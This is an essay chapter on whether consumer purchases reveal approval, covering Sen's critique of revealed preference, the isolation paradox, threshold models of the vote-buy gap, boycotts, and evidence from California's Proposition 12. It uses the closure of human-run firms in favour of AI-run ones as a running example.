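A dinner guest looks at a fruit basket with one apple left in it. She can take the apple, which we call $y$, or take nothing, which we call $x$. She would like the apple, but it is the last one, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple, $z$, she would have taken $y$. Writing $C$ for what she chooses from a menu, we have

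$$C(\{x,y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x,y,z\}) = \{y\}.$$

These choices break the weak axiom, because she took $y$ when she could have had $x$, and $x$ when she could have had $y$. They also break a simpler condition, which Sen himself had earlier named α. It applies when a person faces a menu $T$ and then a smaller menu $S$, all of whose options were also in $T$:

$$\text{if } y \in C(T) \text{ and } y \in S \subseteq T, \text{ then } y \in C(S).$$

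If someone picks an option from a larger menu, she should still be willing to pick it when we remove some of the others. But the guest gives up the apple she wanted when we remove the one she didn't want. Nobody at the table would think her confused, because she likes apples but doesn't take the last one.

Economists call this menu dependence, because how she ranks two options depends on what else is on offer. One cause is good manners, and another is that people learn things from a menu. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) works through a second example in detail. A distant acquaintance invites a man to tea, and he chooses to go rather than stay at home. When the acquaintance offers cocaine as well, he stays at home. He likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine least. When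 only tea is offered, he accepts a small risk that people take cocaine in the house, but he learns from the offer of cocaine that they do.

A shopper could do the same with bread. Suppose she buys a chain's ordinary loaf every week until the chain advertises a more expensive one from its "human-managed branches". She doesn't want the more expensive loaf, but she now realises that humans don't manage the other branches, so she buys her bread elsewhere.

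In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argued that people also care about how an outcome comes about. A guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't rush to claim it. Either way, he would end up in the same chair, so what Sen called the "culmination outcome" is the same. The "comprehensive outcome" includes the process, and it differs because rushing to claim the chair would be greedy.

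Cudd describes a similar case of a basket holding several apples and one mango. Someone who likes mangoes best may leave the mango if others have yet to choose, but take it if everyone else has had a turn. So the choice can depend on who is choosing and when, as well as on what is in the basket.

None of these stories shows how often people behave this way. Most of us aren't being polite when we choose between two loaves in a supermarket, and an economist may find few reversals there. But Sen only needed possible cases, since he was arguing against the claim that a rational person must satisfy these conditions.

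### Toothpaste and rivers

Sen came closest to Sagoff's question in *Environmental Evaluation and Social Choice* (1995). Economists had been using a survey method called contingent valuation to put a price on environmental damage, including the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. They added up people's answers much as they would add up sales.

Sen objected to this comparison with a market. A decision about whether to protect a river is a social choice, by which he meant that everyone involved has to compare whole states of society, including what other people do. A shopper only compares goods for her own use. He gave an example in a later article, *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000). What he would pay for toothpaste doesn't depend on what his neighbour pays for hers, but it would be very strange if what he would give to save part of nature had nothing to do with what others were giving.

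Suppose a resident would give £50 a year to keep human-run bakeries in her town if at least four hundred neighbours did the same, and nothing otherwise. An analyst who asks how much she would pay must first tell her how many neighbours will contribute. Otherwise, she could honestly answer either £50 or zero. When she buys bread, nobody asks what she would give if her neighbours contributed too.

Sen drew the contrast a little too sharply. What someone will pay for a telephone also depends on how many other people have one, and markets sell telephones perfectly well. But she buys a telephone to use it, and she can decide whether it is worth the price to her. Her £50 for the bakeries is a contribution to something that she and her neighbours would have to bring about together.

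This argument is also a reason not to rely too quickly on surveys to support Sagoff. If a poll finds that most residents would "pay more to keep human-run shops", we still need to know what they assumed everyone else would do.

### Redescribing the options

Economists can reply to the apple example that Sen used the same letter for two different options: taking the last apple, and taking an apple while leaving one for somebody else. The guest prefers the second to taking nothing, and taking nothing to the first. Described this way, her choices are consistent.

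Bossert and Suzumura offer a tidier version without redescribing the apples. They add a list of norms, each of which forbids picking a certain option from a certain menu. The example has one norm, which forbids taking $y$ from $\{x,y\}$. The economist then compares the guest's choice only with the options that the norms allowed. When there was one apple, she was allowed only to take nothing, so we can't infer from her choice whether she likes apples. When there were two, she took an apple although she could have taken nothing, which shows that she likes an apple at least as much as nothing. This seems right. Sen had shown in 1997 that economists could represent such people as maximising within constraints they impose on themselves.

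But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on the economist's list of norms, apart from requiring that every menu leave the person something she may choose. He could therefore look at what she picked from each menu and declare that a norm forbade everything else, and her choices would pass the test whatever they were. To avoid this, he has to know which norms she really follows, and he can't learn that from the choices he is trying to explain.

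Redescription has a similar danger. If "an apple from a basket of one" and "an apple from a basket of two" always count as different things, then no option ever appears on two menus, and no one can be inconsistent. The philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only when it is reasonable to prefer one to the other. Most people would agree that the last apple passes this test, but they would be relying on a judgement about reasons, which is what Sen said the theory needed.

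Even if we accept the redescription, it makes the guest's choices coherent, and the man with the sales figures needs more than that. However the loaves are described, the shopper's options still don't include an economy with human-run firms. A fuller description may even weaken his case. Buying the cheap loaf while the old bakery is busy next door is a different option from buying it when the old bakery is about to close, so her purchases in the first year don't show what she would have done in the last.

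### Doing without minds

Some economists reply that Sen is attacking a claim they never made. They don't use "preference" to mean anything in a person's mind, so his points about motives don't count against their view.

The game theorist Ken Binmore took this position on the prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen (2011) sets out Binmore's argument at length in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. Binmore's players, Adam and Eve, can each play Dove (keep quiet) or Hawk (confess). If both play Dove, they get 3 each, and if both play Hawk, they get 2 each. If only one plays Hawk, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1.

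Binmore says we fill in these numbers by asking what Adam would do if he knew Eve's move. If he would play Hawk against Dove, we give him a higher number for Hawk than for Dove in that case, and we do the same for whatever he would choose against Hawk. The numbers record what he would choose, so it is nonsense to say that he chooses Hawk *because* its number is higher. Binmore adds that anything that moves Adam, including sympathy and commitment, should go into the numbers before the analysis starts. If a rule against informing would keep him quiet, he is playing some game other than the prisoner's dilemma.

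This is useful because it stops critics from adding new motives after they have described a game. It also explains why game theorists are so confident that players in a true prisoner's dilemma will play Hawk.

Lehtinen agrees with that prediction but denies that we can get the numbers from choices. Adam picks a move without knowing Eve's, so he never chooses between the four outcomes, and we see only the one that results. To learn how he ranks the others, we would have to put him in a different situation, in which Eve had already moved. And if we may consider choices that the players don't face in the game, we should also consider a choice between both playing Dove and both playing Hawk, in which they would choose both playing Dove.

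Even on Binmore's reading, sales figures may not show which overall outcome shoppers prefer. If every payoff is derived from choices, Adam and Eve still end up with 2 each, though both prefer the outcome that gives them 3 each. Each did what they most preferred, given what the other did. A shopper could be in the same position.

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made a more general defence, in reply to researchers who wanted to test economic theory with brain scans. They argued that an economic model is about what people choose, so only evidence about choices can confirm or refute it. On their account, an economist who says that a policy makes someone better off means that the person would choose it, and isn't offering therapy or a view about happiness.

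This is a coherent way to do economics, and it may be a good way to forecast bread sales. But it doesn't support the claim that the shoppers approved of the closures, because approval is an attitude and Gul and Pesendorfer make no claims about attitudes. Translated into their terms, the claim is that residents would choose an economy of AI-run firms over one that kept some human-run firms. Residents have never faced that choice in a shop. A referendum would come closer to offering it, so on this view a vote could be better evidence than a purchase.

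The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) is probably the theory's most careful defence. Critics had argued that we can't interpret a choice without knowing what the person believes, so the theory can't avoid claims about the mind. Thoma accepts a small part of this. Economists have to describe the options as the chooser understands them, and so must say something about her beliefs. But they can still use "preference" to mean a pattern in her choices, without any further claim about her mind.

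Her concession is sensible, and it makes the inference from the sales figures harder, because ordinary shoppers don't see themselves as choosing between two kinds of economy.

### Preference, all things considered

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, accepts much of Sen's critique but thinks Sen drew the wrong conclusion about terminology. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he rejects the idea that choices define preferences. Like Guala, he holds that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo could have had a life with Juliet, but he kills himself because he believes she is dead. It would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death to a life with her.

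Sen responded to such problems by distinguishing several things that people call preferences, whereas Hausman would keep only one. For him, a preference is a person's ranking of alternatives after she has considered everything that matters to her, including her tastes, friends and principles. On this account, the silent prisoner does prefer to keep quiet, because not being an informer matters more to him than getting a shorter sentence. The person who campaigns against torture out of commitment also prefers to campaign, even though it makes her worse off.

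Hausman's usage is clearer than Sen's in some ways. It avoids the odd result that someone who keeps a promise after careful thought has acted against her preferences. It also avoids Kopp's mistake about the man ready to hang in another's place, because Hausman doesn't say that people benefit from whatever they prefer. He thinks preferences are a guide to welfare only when people are looking after their own interests and know what those are.

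Sen's distinctions remain, though, as distinctions between the motives behind a ranking. We still want to know whether the prisoner kept quiet out of principle or affection, because that helps us predict what he will do with a partner he dislikes. The motive also matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change his mind.

Hausman's reply connects preference with approval more closely than the others do, since a ranking that includes a person's principles will include her views about how society should be. A shopper's complete ranking may well include her views about AI-run firms. But she may buy the cheap loaf only because she believes her purchase won't affect which firms survive, so we can't infer her ranking from it, just as we can't infer Romeo's from his death.

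### Can anyone act on a goal that isn't hers?

In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), Philip Pettit objects to the most radical part of Sen's view, that a committed person may act on something other than her own goals. Cudd reports that Pettit distinguishes two kinds of commitment. In a goal-modifying commitment, a person takes on a new goal. A resident who used to care only about cheap bread might come to want the old bakery to survive, and then act on that. In a goal-displacing commitment, she sets her own goals aside and acts on someone else's without making them hers.

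Pettit accepts that people can take on new goals, but he doubts that a person can act on a goal that isn't in some sense her own. To act intentionally is to act for the sake of some aim. If the aim isn't hers, it is hard to see why she acts, or why the action counts as hers.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen answered with an example from an aeroplane. You have a window seat and are enjoying the sun. The man beside you asks you to pull down the blind so that he can see the silly computer game he is playing. You think the game is a waste of his time, and you would like to keep the view, but you pull down the blind. Sen argued that you do this because you accept that he may pursue his own goals, not because winning the game, or even helping him to win it, has become one of yours.

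Pettit can reply that you did have a goal, to be considerate, and I think most readers will find that answer appealing.

Cudd looks for a middle way in what she calls tacit commitments, which are norms that people follow without putting them into words. Someone who joins the back of a queue usually hasn't adopted orderly queuing as a goal or weighed it against getting served sooner. The action is still hers, because she would recognise the norm if asked about it.

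The disagreement matters for the theory of action. If Pettit is right, Sen has to give up his claim that commitment can replace a person's own goals. But he can still claim that people often act against their own welfare, and he needs only that claim to argue against definitional egoism.

The disagreement between Pettit and Sen matters less for what we can learn from a receipt. Suppose a woman has promised her brother, who works at the AI-run bakery, that she will buy her bread there until his trial period ends. Pettit would say that keeping the promise is one of her goals, and Sen might say that it limits how she pursues her goals. Either way, she could buy a loaf there every morning and still think that people should run the town's bakeries.

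## How can every buyer help bring about a result that every buyer would vote against?

In the 1950s, people in Ithaca, New York, could leave town by car, bus, plane or train. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to travel in bad weather. On fine days most people traveled some other way, and the railway couldn't cover its costs from the remaining trips. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, it shut the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters.

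Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist who later oversaw the deregulation of American airlines, used the loss of Ithaca's passenger trains as the leading example in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). Travellers decided one trip at a time, and each reasonably assumed that the train would still be there next week, since one unsold ticket doesn't close a railway. The company decided whether to run trains at all by adding up thousands of these small decisions, and no traveller ever had the chance to choose between a town with trains and a town without them.

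Kahn illustrated the general point with a hundred consumers. If each chooses some option, the market may respond with a large change that none of them considered and that the same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for. He didn't claim that they would always have voted against it. Sometimes people stop buying a product and are content to see it disappear, as with most typewriters.

He also proposed a way to tell the cases apart. Each resident asks herself how much she would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If she would pledge more than she now spends on tickets, the railway's income understates what the service is worth to her. Suppose the line loses $100,000 a year, and 5,000 residents would each pledge $30 more than they now spend, so that they could get out of town in a snowstorm. The extra pledges total $150,000, which is more than the loss,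 so closing the line would be a mistake. If the line loses $200,000 a year, the extra pledges don't cover the loss, and closing it may be right even though everyone would be sorry.

If the railway had tried to sell such pledges, it would have faced a free-rider problem, because a resident who pledged nothing could still buy a ticket on the next snowy day.

Ithaca is an imperfect example because the railroad also had a say in whether the line closed. According to American Heritage, a president of the Southern Pacific railroad admitted that most railroads would like to leave the passenger business completely. The major American railroads had 47,797 passenger cars in 1929 and 10,687 in 1966. A company that wanted to get out might have closed the Ithaca line even if the residents had pledged generously. Kahn's argument about the travellers still holds, but we can't be sure that their small decisions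 alone closed the line.

The travellers also lost something they would have used themselves, whereas someone who regrets the closure of the last human-run bakery may never have liked its bread. To understand her position, we need to explain how people can bring about a loss that doesn't affect their own shopping.

### The isolation paradox

Stephen Marglin, whom Sagoff quoted on the economic man and the citizen, gave such an account in 1963, in an article about saving for future generations. Sen developed it into a general form in 1967. Suppose ten people are alive now, and each cares a little about people who aren't born yet. If anyone saves a dollar for those future people, each of the ten values the result at 20 cents.

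Each person will choose not to save the dollar on her own, because saving it is worth only 20 cents to her. This is true even if the other nine save, since she enjoys the thought of their nine dollars anyway and her own dollar still adds only 20 cents. But if a law made all ten save, each would give up one dollar and get something she values at two dollars. All ten would therefore vote for the law, even though none would save without it.

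Sen called this the isolation paradox. Whatever the others do, each person prefers not to contribute, yet all of them prefer a rule that makes everyone contribute. It has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, with more people.

Sen distinguished this from what he called an assurance problem, in which a person is willing to contribute if the others do. Suppose a resident likes doing her part in a common effort but feels foolish doing it alone, so she would gladly pay more at the human-run bakery as long as her neighbours did too. If everyone is like her, the town can settle on the human-run bakery, with nobody wanting to leave, or on the AI-run bakery, with nobody wanting to be the first to go back.

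The right remedy depends on which problem the town has. In an assurance problem, the residents need only a good reason to trust one another. A public meeting might be enough, or a window sticker that shows who has joined. In an isolation paradox, trust doesn't help, and may make things worse because free riding feels safe. The residents then need a rule that binds all of them, or some penalty for leaving.

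It is hard to tell from sales which of the two problems a town has, because everyone may end up buying the cheap loaf in either case.

### A model with two thresholds

In *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, food economists Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) turned this idea into a simple model to explain why Californians voted to ban eggs from caged hens when most of the eggs they bought came from caged hens. The model works for any cheap product that people dislike being bought, whether the buyer is themselves or someone else.

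Suppose a shopper saves $s$ by buying the cheap product. Each purchase of it, whether hers or someone else's, does her harm equivalent to losing $h$ in money. If $n$ people in total buy it, her total harm is $n$ times $h$.

In the shop, she can't do anything about the other people's purchases. If she buys the cheap product she saves $s$ and adds $h$ to her own harm, so she buys it if $h$ is smaller than $s$. A ban is different, because it removes all $n$ purchases at once. It costs her the saving $s$ and spares her $n$ times $h$. So

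$$\text{she buys the cheap product if } h < s, \qquad \text{and supports a ban if } h > \frac{s}{n}.$$

In a large market, $s/n$ is a tiny sum. Anyone whose harm falls between $s/n$ and $s$ will buy the product and vote to ban it, acting in her own interest both times.

In an invented example, two towns, Ashby and Barton, have 10,000 shoppers each, and every shopper can save $10 by buying from AI-run firms. In Ashby, each such purchase costs every resident a fifth of a cent, perhaps because residents value having human-run firms in town and each purchase weakens those firms slightly. In Barton, it costs every resident a twentieth of a cent.

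| | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for each shopper | $10 | $10 |
| Harm to each resident from one purchase | $0.002 | $0.0005 |
| Harm to each resident from 10,000 purchases | $20 | $5 |
| Result for each resident, compared with a ban | $10 worse off | $5 better off |

Every shopper in both towns compares $10 with a fraction of a cent and buys from the AI-run firm. But the threshold for supporting a ban is a tenth of a cent ($10 divided by 10,000). Everyone in Ashby is above that threshold and would vote for a ban, while everyone in Barton is below it and would vote against one.

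An economist who had only the receipts couldn't tell the towns apart. Both towns' receipts show the same 10,000 purchases, at the same prices, by people who were all free to shop elsewhere. If he concluded that people had accepted the AI-run firms, he would be right about Barton and wrong about Ashby. He would also need to know how much the residents mind, which the sales don't show.

Ashby is also an example of an isolation paradox. A resident who shops at the human-run firms while everyone else uses the AI-run ones still suffers nearly all of the $20 harm and loses her $10 saving. If everyone else stays with the human-run firms, she gains almost $10 by switching to the AI-run ones.

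In most real towns, people would differ in how much they mind. Vukina and colleagues assume that some shoppers don't mind at all and that the harm to the rest is spread evenly between zero and a maximum. They define the vote-buy gap as the share of people who vote for a ban minus the share who already buy the alternative. Suppose that 30 per cent of shoppers in a town of 10,000 don't mind AI-run firms, and that the harm to the others ranges up to $12.50 per purchase. Only the 14 per cent of shoppers whose harm exceeds $10 pay extra for a human-run firm. Practically all of the 70 per cent who mind will support a ban, because the threshold for supporting it is now about an eighth of a cent. The gap is therefore 56 percentage points.

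The model also predicts a wider gap where the cheap product saves people more money, because a bigger saving leads more shoppers to buy it but hardly changes how anyone votes. The gap should be narrower where more people don't mind the product at all, since they neither pay extra to avoid it nor vote to ban it.

The model explains the votes much better than it explains the 14 per cent who pay extra. In the model, a shopper pays $10 more at the human-run firm only if she suffers at least $10 of harm each time anyone in town uses an AI-run one. With 8,600 such purchases, her harm would come to at least $86,000. Hardly anyone suffers that much, so the people who pay extra in real shops must have some other reason, such as better bread, concern for their neighbours, or what Sen called commitment.

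The model also doesn't imply that a ban is a good idea whenever a majority wants one. Suppose 6,000 of Ashby's residents suffer slightly more than a tenth of a cent from each purchase, so each loses $11 in all but saves $10, while the other 4,000 don't mind. The ban passes with 60 per cent of the vote. It leaves each of the 6,000 $1 better off and each of the 4,000 $10 worse off, so the town loses $34,000 overall.

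### Would people who cared pay more?

The man with the sales figures replies that nobody stopped Ashby's residents from paying $10 more at a human-run firm, and that some of them would have done so if they really minded losing those firms.

But a resident of Ashby who pays the $10 prevents only one of the 10,000 purchases that harm her, which spares her a fifth of a cent. She might happily pay $15 for a town where people run the firms, but it would still be silly of her to pay $10 to avoid a fifth of a cent of harm. Her refusal to pay shows only that one purchase harms her by less than $10. Multiplying by 10,000 shows only that her total harm is below $100,000, a limit so high that nearly any harm to nearly anyone would fall below it.

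The reply is stronger if "cared" means caring about other people. Buying from an AI-run firm harms each of Ashby's 10,000 residents by a fifth of a cent, or $20 altogether. A shopper who gave her neighbours' losses at least half the weight of her own would count that as $10 or more, and would shop elsewhere if she believed that her choice would prevent it. Since everyone in Ashby buys from the AI-run firms, we can infer that nobody there both cares that much about her neighbours and believes that her choice would prevent the harm. We learn something about the residents' characters from this, but not whether they like the result, because even a completely selfish resident would vote for the ban.

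Sagoff bought disposable bottles but urged his state senator to outlaw them, and Michigan's voters showed a similar split in 1976. They approved refundable deposits on beer and soft-drink containers by 64 per cent to 36, Vukina and colleagues recall, although returnables then made up less than 15 per cent of the beer containers people bought and less than 25 per cent of the soft-drink containers. One returned bottle makes no visible difference to the litter on a beach, but a law that covers everyone's bottles does. Comparing the vote with the purchases is a little rough, because the purchase figures are shares of containers rather than of people, and someone who drank no beer could vote for the deposit on beer containers at no cost to himself.

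### What one refusal changes

So far we have assumed that if a shopper refuses the cheap product, total purchases fall by exactly one. In a market they may fall by less, because her refusal slightly lowers demand and therefore the price, which leads other people to buy more.

Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, show that this effect persists in a large market, even though a single shopper hardly moves the price. If the market is ten times larger, her refusal moves the price by a tenth as much, but ten times as many people respond to the change, so their total response stays about the same size.

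Write $S'$ for how much production rises when the price rises slightly, and $D'$ for how much other people's purchases change, which is a negative number. For each purchase that she gives up, total production falls by

$$\frac{S'}{S' - D'}.$$

Suppose that when the price of a loaf falls by a cent, bakeries bake three fewer loaves and other shoppers buy one more. Then $S'$ is 3 and $D'$ is −1, so the fraction is three quarters. If she gives up one loaf, the bakeries bake three quarters of a loaf less, and other people eat the remaining quarter.

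How much this matters depends on supply. If bakeries can bake more or fewer loaves at about the same cost per loaf, the price barely moves and total sales fall by nearly as much as she stops buying. If they can't easily change how much they bake, other people buy most of the bread she gives up. The first case includes firms that can serve another customer at almost no extra cost, as many AI-run firms might. If so, the lower price is not a very good excuse for buying from them.

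Where the effect is large, even a very considerate shopper can end up buying the harmful product. Suppose a resident of Ashby cares about her neighbours as much as about herself, so she counts the full $20 of harm from each purchase. If other people take up 60 per cent of whatever she gives up, her refusal prevents only $8 of harm and costs her $10, so she buys from the AI-run firm. Kaufmann and colleagues prove more generally that people in their model buy too much of the harmful product even when every consumer gives the harm as much weight as a benevolent planner would. They would not do so if each made the product at home, because giving something up would not then make it cheaper for anybody else.

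The problem is worse when shoppers choose between a harmful product and a harmless one that they otherwise like equally well. If the human-run bakery can bake only 200 loaves a day and always sells out, a resident who switches to it out of principle sends some other customer to the AI-run bakery, and both shops sell as much as before. The same thing can happen through prices. In the model, there is always an outcome in which the two products cost the same and no single shopper's choice between them changes the total harm, so shoppers who care about the harm behave just like those who don't.

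Kaufmann and colleagues warn against concluding from sales in that market that nobody cared, even though the better product had no advantage. They say that what people pay to avoid a harm gives only a lower bound on how much they care about it. If the two products differ enough in the harm they do, the model also allows a better outcome, in which the harmless product has a higher price and some buyers gladly pay it.

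In October 2023, the same economists surveyed 2,000 American consumers to see whether ordinary shoppers think about any of this. They asked some respondents, for example, what would happen to world fuel consumption if they cut their own by 200 gallons a year. Averaged over eight products, 54 per cent said that total consumption would fall by the same amount as their own. Another 38 per cent expected a smaller effect, and most of those expected none. A few described the price mechanism, but more said that one person is too small to matter.

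The economists also asked survey respondents what they would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm such as carbon emissions. Half would pay only if the total harm fell. About a fifth would pay the same amount even if it made no difference to the total. The sample had too many graduates and Democrats, though the results held up when the economists corrected for that. The survey also recorded what people said they would pay rather than what they paid. Still, the answers suggest that some people buy the cheap product because they think refusing it is pointless.

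Many of those people underestimate their effect. In the one-product model, refusing to buy always prevents some harm, and the economists advise a shopper who cares to change what she buys.

A similar correction applies when the harm comes all at once, as when a bakery closes. Most customers who leave change nothing, because the bakery would have stayed open or closed anyway. But if a particular purchase has one chance in 10,000 of closing the bakery, and the closure costs every resident $20, then on average that purchase costs each resident a fifth of a cent, the same figure as for Ashby. A purchase can therefore do $20 of harm to the town on average, even though it almost certainly makes no difference.

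### Boycotts and votes

A boycott is an attempt to get many people to refuse to buy at the same time. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares boycotts with shareholder votes at company meetings. Each firm in the model either pollutes or pays to be clean. Each person gives a weight to how her choices affect others, from zero if she is purely selfish to one if she counts others' losses as much as her own.

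The economists take figures from a case involving the chemical company DuPont, in which pollution did $350 million of harm and would have cost $19 million to avoid. If shareholders vote for the clean method and the vote passes, a small shareholder loses 19 cents in share value and the world gains $331 million. Anyone who cares even slightly about other people will vote yes, so the vote passes if most shareholders care that much.

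Someone who sells her shares in protest, or boycotts the product, is in a much weaker position. She bears the cost of her protest herself and moves the firms only a little, partly because indifferent people buy whatever she avoids once it becomes cheaper. With the DuPont figures, nobody will sell in protest unless somebody gives strangers' losses at least 4 per cent of the weight she gives her own. The model gives the same condition for a boycott, which can't get going unless

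$$\text{weight on others} \times \text{harm} \ge \tfrac{3}{4} \times \text{cost of avoiding it}$$

for at least the most caring consumer. Four per cent may not sound like much, but in the DuPont case the harm was eighteen times the cost. Where it is only twice the cost, as in Ashby, the same condition requires a weight of three eighths, and few people care that much about strangers. For a boycott to turn *every* firm clean, even the least caring consumer would have to meet the condition. Otherwise the selfish buyers keep some polluting firms in business.

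Boycotts do have an advantage over votes when most people don't care at all. A vote then fails, while a determined minority of buyers may still get some firms to change. But the minority may also succeed when avoiding the harm costs more than the harm itself, so a boycott's success doesn't show that its goal was a good one.

In Broccardo and colleagues' model, the condition for joining a boycott gets easier to meet as more people join, so there can be one outcome in which nobody boycotts and another in which everybody who cares does. This resembles an assurance problem and explains why the first large or famous participant can matter so much. Keeping people in the boycott is harder, because once enough firms have become clean, each boycotter would like to return to the cheaper product. Firms that foresee this have less reason to change in the first place.

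The comparison makes votes look better than they are in some ways. It assumes that shareholders know how much harm their company does and what it would cost to stop, and that they vote as if the result depended on them. Even a successful vote may not last, because shareholders can later sell their shares to someone who will reverse it. Suppose a share is worth $90 if the company stays clean and $100 if it pollutes. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $95 to everyone who sells now, and says he will force the rest to sell at $92 if he gets control. A small shareholder does better to sell whether or not the bid succeeds, and she can't stop it alone. Everyone therefore sells, including people who would have voted against the bid. Court rulings and companies' own defences have since made such takeovers much harder in the United States. A bidder who planned to replace a firm's managers with AI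 systems could make the same offer.

### When ethical buying works

Some people will still pay more to avoid taking part in harm, or to protect strangers, even in a market. For *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up laboratory markets in Switzerland where making a product cheaply harmed people outside the trade, and a costlier method reduced the harm. Many buyers and sellers kept choosing the costlier method, and its products sold at a higher price. A selfish buyer in the threshold model would never pay that premium.

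Talking about the harm may not help much. Arregui Alegria's *Can social awareness campaigns make markets more responsible* describes a Lund University study which found that conversation helped people agree on the right thing to do, but didn't always persuade them to give up money for it. We should expect this if people already agreed about the harm and were held back by the cost of acting alone.

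Boycotts are popular, but their record of success is mixed. In *Exit vs. Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales mention the American colonists' refusal of English tea and the Montgomery bus boycott, and cite a survey in which 38 per cent of Americans said they were boycotting at least one company. A 1985 study that they cite in the longer article found that 24 of 90 boycotts achieved at least part of what their organisers wanted. One later study found that sales of French wine in America fell by 26 per cent after France opposed the Iraq war, but another disputed this.

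Research reviewed by Broccardo and colleagues found that successful boycotts work mostly by damaging a company's reputation in the press, rather than through lost sales. This makes sense because one refusal barely reduces demand, but a newspaper story about a shopper who changes bakeries can reach people who would never have noticed the missing sale. The Montgomery bus boycott was unusual because Black residents made up most of the company's passengers, and even there it took a court ruling to end segregated seating.

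Large buyers have an easier time, partly because others can check their promises. When Unilever announced in June 2020 that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year, anyone could check whether it kept its word. A city council that buys bread for every school in town might also be able to keep a human-run bakery open with its contract alone.

Shoppers can sometimes put themselves in the council's position by making their promises conditional. Kahn's prepaid tickets could work this way if the railway collected the money only once enough people had signed up. Suppose a pledge to shop at human-run firms takes effect only if all 10,000 of Ashby's residents sign it. Each signature is then decisive, so a resident who would lose $20 to save $10 has good reason to sign, provided the pledge is enforceable once it takes effect. However, any one resident can block the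 pledge by refusing to sign. The organisers could require only 8,000 signatures, but then each resident may hope to be among the 2,000 who don't sign.

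## Do people vote against what they buy?

In November 2018, about 62 per cent of California voters supported Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Yet only about 15 per cent of the eggs sold in the state that year were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen on average, so someone who ate 300 eggs a year, roughly the state average, could have switched for about $34.

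Vukina and colleagues tested their threshold model against a real vote by matching election results from 18,837 precincts with egg sales at 877 shops that stocked both cage-free and conventional eggs. The vote-buy gap, which is the share of votes for the ban minus the cage-free share of egg sales, was 47 percentage points in the average precinct.

Suppose each voter bought only one kind of egg, and voters as a group bought the same mix as everyone else. Even if every cage-free buyer voted for the ban, they would account for only 15 points of the 62 per cent who supported it. The other 47 points must have come from people who bought eggs from caged hens and voted for the ban. If some cage-free buyers voted no, even more people did both.

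Neither assumption is quite right, because sales records count eggs rather than people, and some people who buy eggs don't vote. But vegans can't explain much of the gap, because 94 per cent of American households buy eggs, according to the WATTAgNet trade article *Do voters know the increased cost of cage free eggs*.

### Where the gap was widest

If the threshold model is right, the gap should be wider where cage-free eggs cost more. It should be narrower where more people are indifferent to hens, or where concern among the rest varies more widely, up to a higher maximum. Prices are easy to observe, but nobody records how many residents of a precinct are indifferent, so Vukina and colleagues used the share of voters registered with right-leaning parties as a proxy. For the range of concern among the rest, they tried income inequality and then the mix of education levels.

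Each effect is reported for a change of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much precincts differ. For party registration, one standard deviation is 19 percentage points, and a precinct with a share of right-leaning voters that much higher typically had a gap about 11 points narrower. An increase of one standard deviation in the price difference widened the gap by about one point. The same increase in income inequality narrowed the gap by a quarter of a point, but widened it among precincts with unusually wide gaps.

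If education is a fair stand-in for the range of feeling about hens, the education result counts against the model, although Vukina and colleagues counted it in the model's favour. The education index is higher where a precinct's residents are more alike. It equals 1 if they all have the same level of education and 0.25 if they are evenly divided among the study's four levels. Vukina and colleagues found a narrower gap where the index was higher, by about three points for the usual step, but the model predicts a narrower gap where people differ more.

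It probably isn't a fair stand-in, and neither is income inequality, since rich and poor residents of a precinct can all feel the same about cages.

Party registration has a much larger effect, but many theories would predict it. A Republican might feel sorry for hens but vote no because she dislikes regulation, while a Democrat might vote yes because people like her do. Earlier studies had found that support for such measures follows party lines. The economists made this problem worse by giving each precinct the egg figures of the zip code that covers most of it. Two precincts in the same zip code can therefore have different gaps only if they voted differently, so within a zip code the regression explains differences in voting, not shopping.

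The price result has a similar weakness. If shoppers buy fewer cage-free eggs where they cost more, the gap will be wider there whatever made people vote for the ban. Shops might also set their prices according to local tastes, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. To deal with this, Vukina and colleagues looked for variables that affect the gap only through prices, and tried income, population and college education. These variables failed a statistical test, as one might expect, since income and education could easily affect votes directly. The researchers distrust the resulting estimates and prefer the simpler ones, arguing that supermarket chains usually set prices for whole regions.

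The precinct data are compatible with the public-good explanation, in which a purchase spares hardly any hens but a ban spares millions. They give us little reason to prefer it to rival explanations. It would help more to test the model's prediction that the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers, but a single statewide vote can't do that.

### A vote on cookies

Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, could test it because they chose the size of the electorate. Lusk describes the procedure in the blog post *Why don't we vote like we shop?* Participants used real money to choose among a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then joined groups of roughly five or fifty, and each group voted on whether to ban the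 cheaper cookie for its members. If the ban passed, the group's members chose again from the remaining options.

In the basic version, about 80 per cent of those who had just chosen a snack made with eggs from caged hens voted to ban it. Because the economists could compare each person's vote with her own purchase, this is better evidence than the precinct data that people vote to ban what they themselves buy.

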